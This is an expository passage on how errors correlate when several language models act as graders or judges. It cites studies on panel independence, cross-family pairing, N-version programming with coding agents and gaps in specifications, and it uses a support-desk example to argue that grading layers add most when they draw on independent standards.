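Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and the errors in their text answers had an average correlation of 0.25. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. Those models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. At that correlation, nine graders are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice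 as independent. Many of the items were ambiguous, but even on the easy ones, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Three model graders that each miss 30% of faults might together miss 8% to 12%. That is three to four times the rate for independent graders, but still much lower than the rate for one grader.

Using graders from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, based on the models' internal activations instead of their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions,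 when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

Models' errors also overlap in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

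Panels can still be worthwhile if the team knows when to trust each grader. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a system to predict which graders would agree with human experts on a particular text, and used only those. Its scores followed the experts' more closely than any single grader's or fixed panel's did. People are still needed to provide the scores it trains on.

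A program and a model seem to share fewer mistakes than two models do. Of the faults that Ghafouri planted in clinical work, 3% got past both the rules and the models' vote, slightly less than the 3.8% expected if the two missed faults independently. But an average over many types of fault can hide a type that gets past nearly everything, like the invented promises in Mohammadi's simulated support desk. The shop should therefore record which layers miss each planted fault and count the joint misses separately for each type.

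Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. A team asks each grader about a claim and its opposite, such as "The reply gives the right waiting time" and "The reply gives a wrong waiting time". A grader that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two graders that accept both share an error. The method can't detect graders that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

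### One specification, the same omissions

Software engineers encountered correlated mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each result. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers try this, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

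Many of these failures came from a few passages in the specification that all the agents had received. Some described a difficult geometric calculation, and others were ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, mainly because two programs could outvote an unusually bad third.

An omission in the specification is worse than a difficult passage, because voting can't correct it. Suppose the shop's policy document covers refund amounts, the customer's agreement and waiting times, but not other questions that customers raise. A developer writes the database check from it, a manager writes the checklist from it, and a model and a trained reviewer both fill in that checklist. All four can do their work perfectly and still pass a reply that ignores the question about Saturday. A better model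 wouldn't help, because no grader has answered a question wrongly.

Unwritten conventions may have a similar effect. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the wrong verdicts in which the classifier Jev was most confident. Three language models given the same written criteria repeated 96% of them, about twice as many as expected if the errors were independent. One possible reason, which the researchers call exploratory, is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the criteria.

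A new layer therefore adds most when its standard comes from a different source than those of the existing layers. The head of support adds more by reading freely with the customer in mind than by filling in the same checklist again. Complaints and repeat contacts also provide a separate standard. If a customer writes again on Friday to ask where the new kettle is, that message reveals the gap even if no policy document mentioned it.
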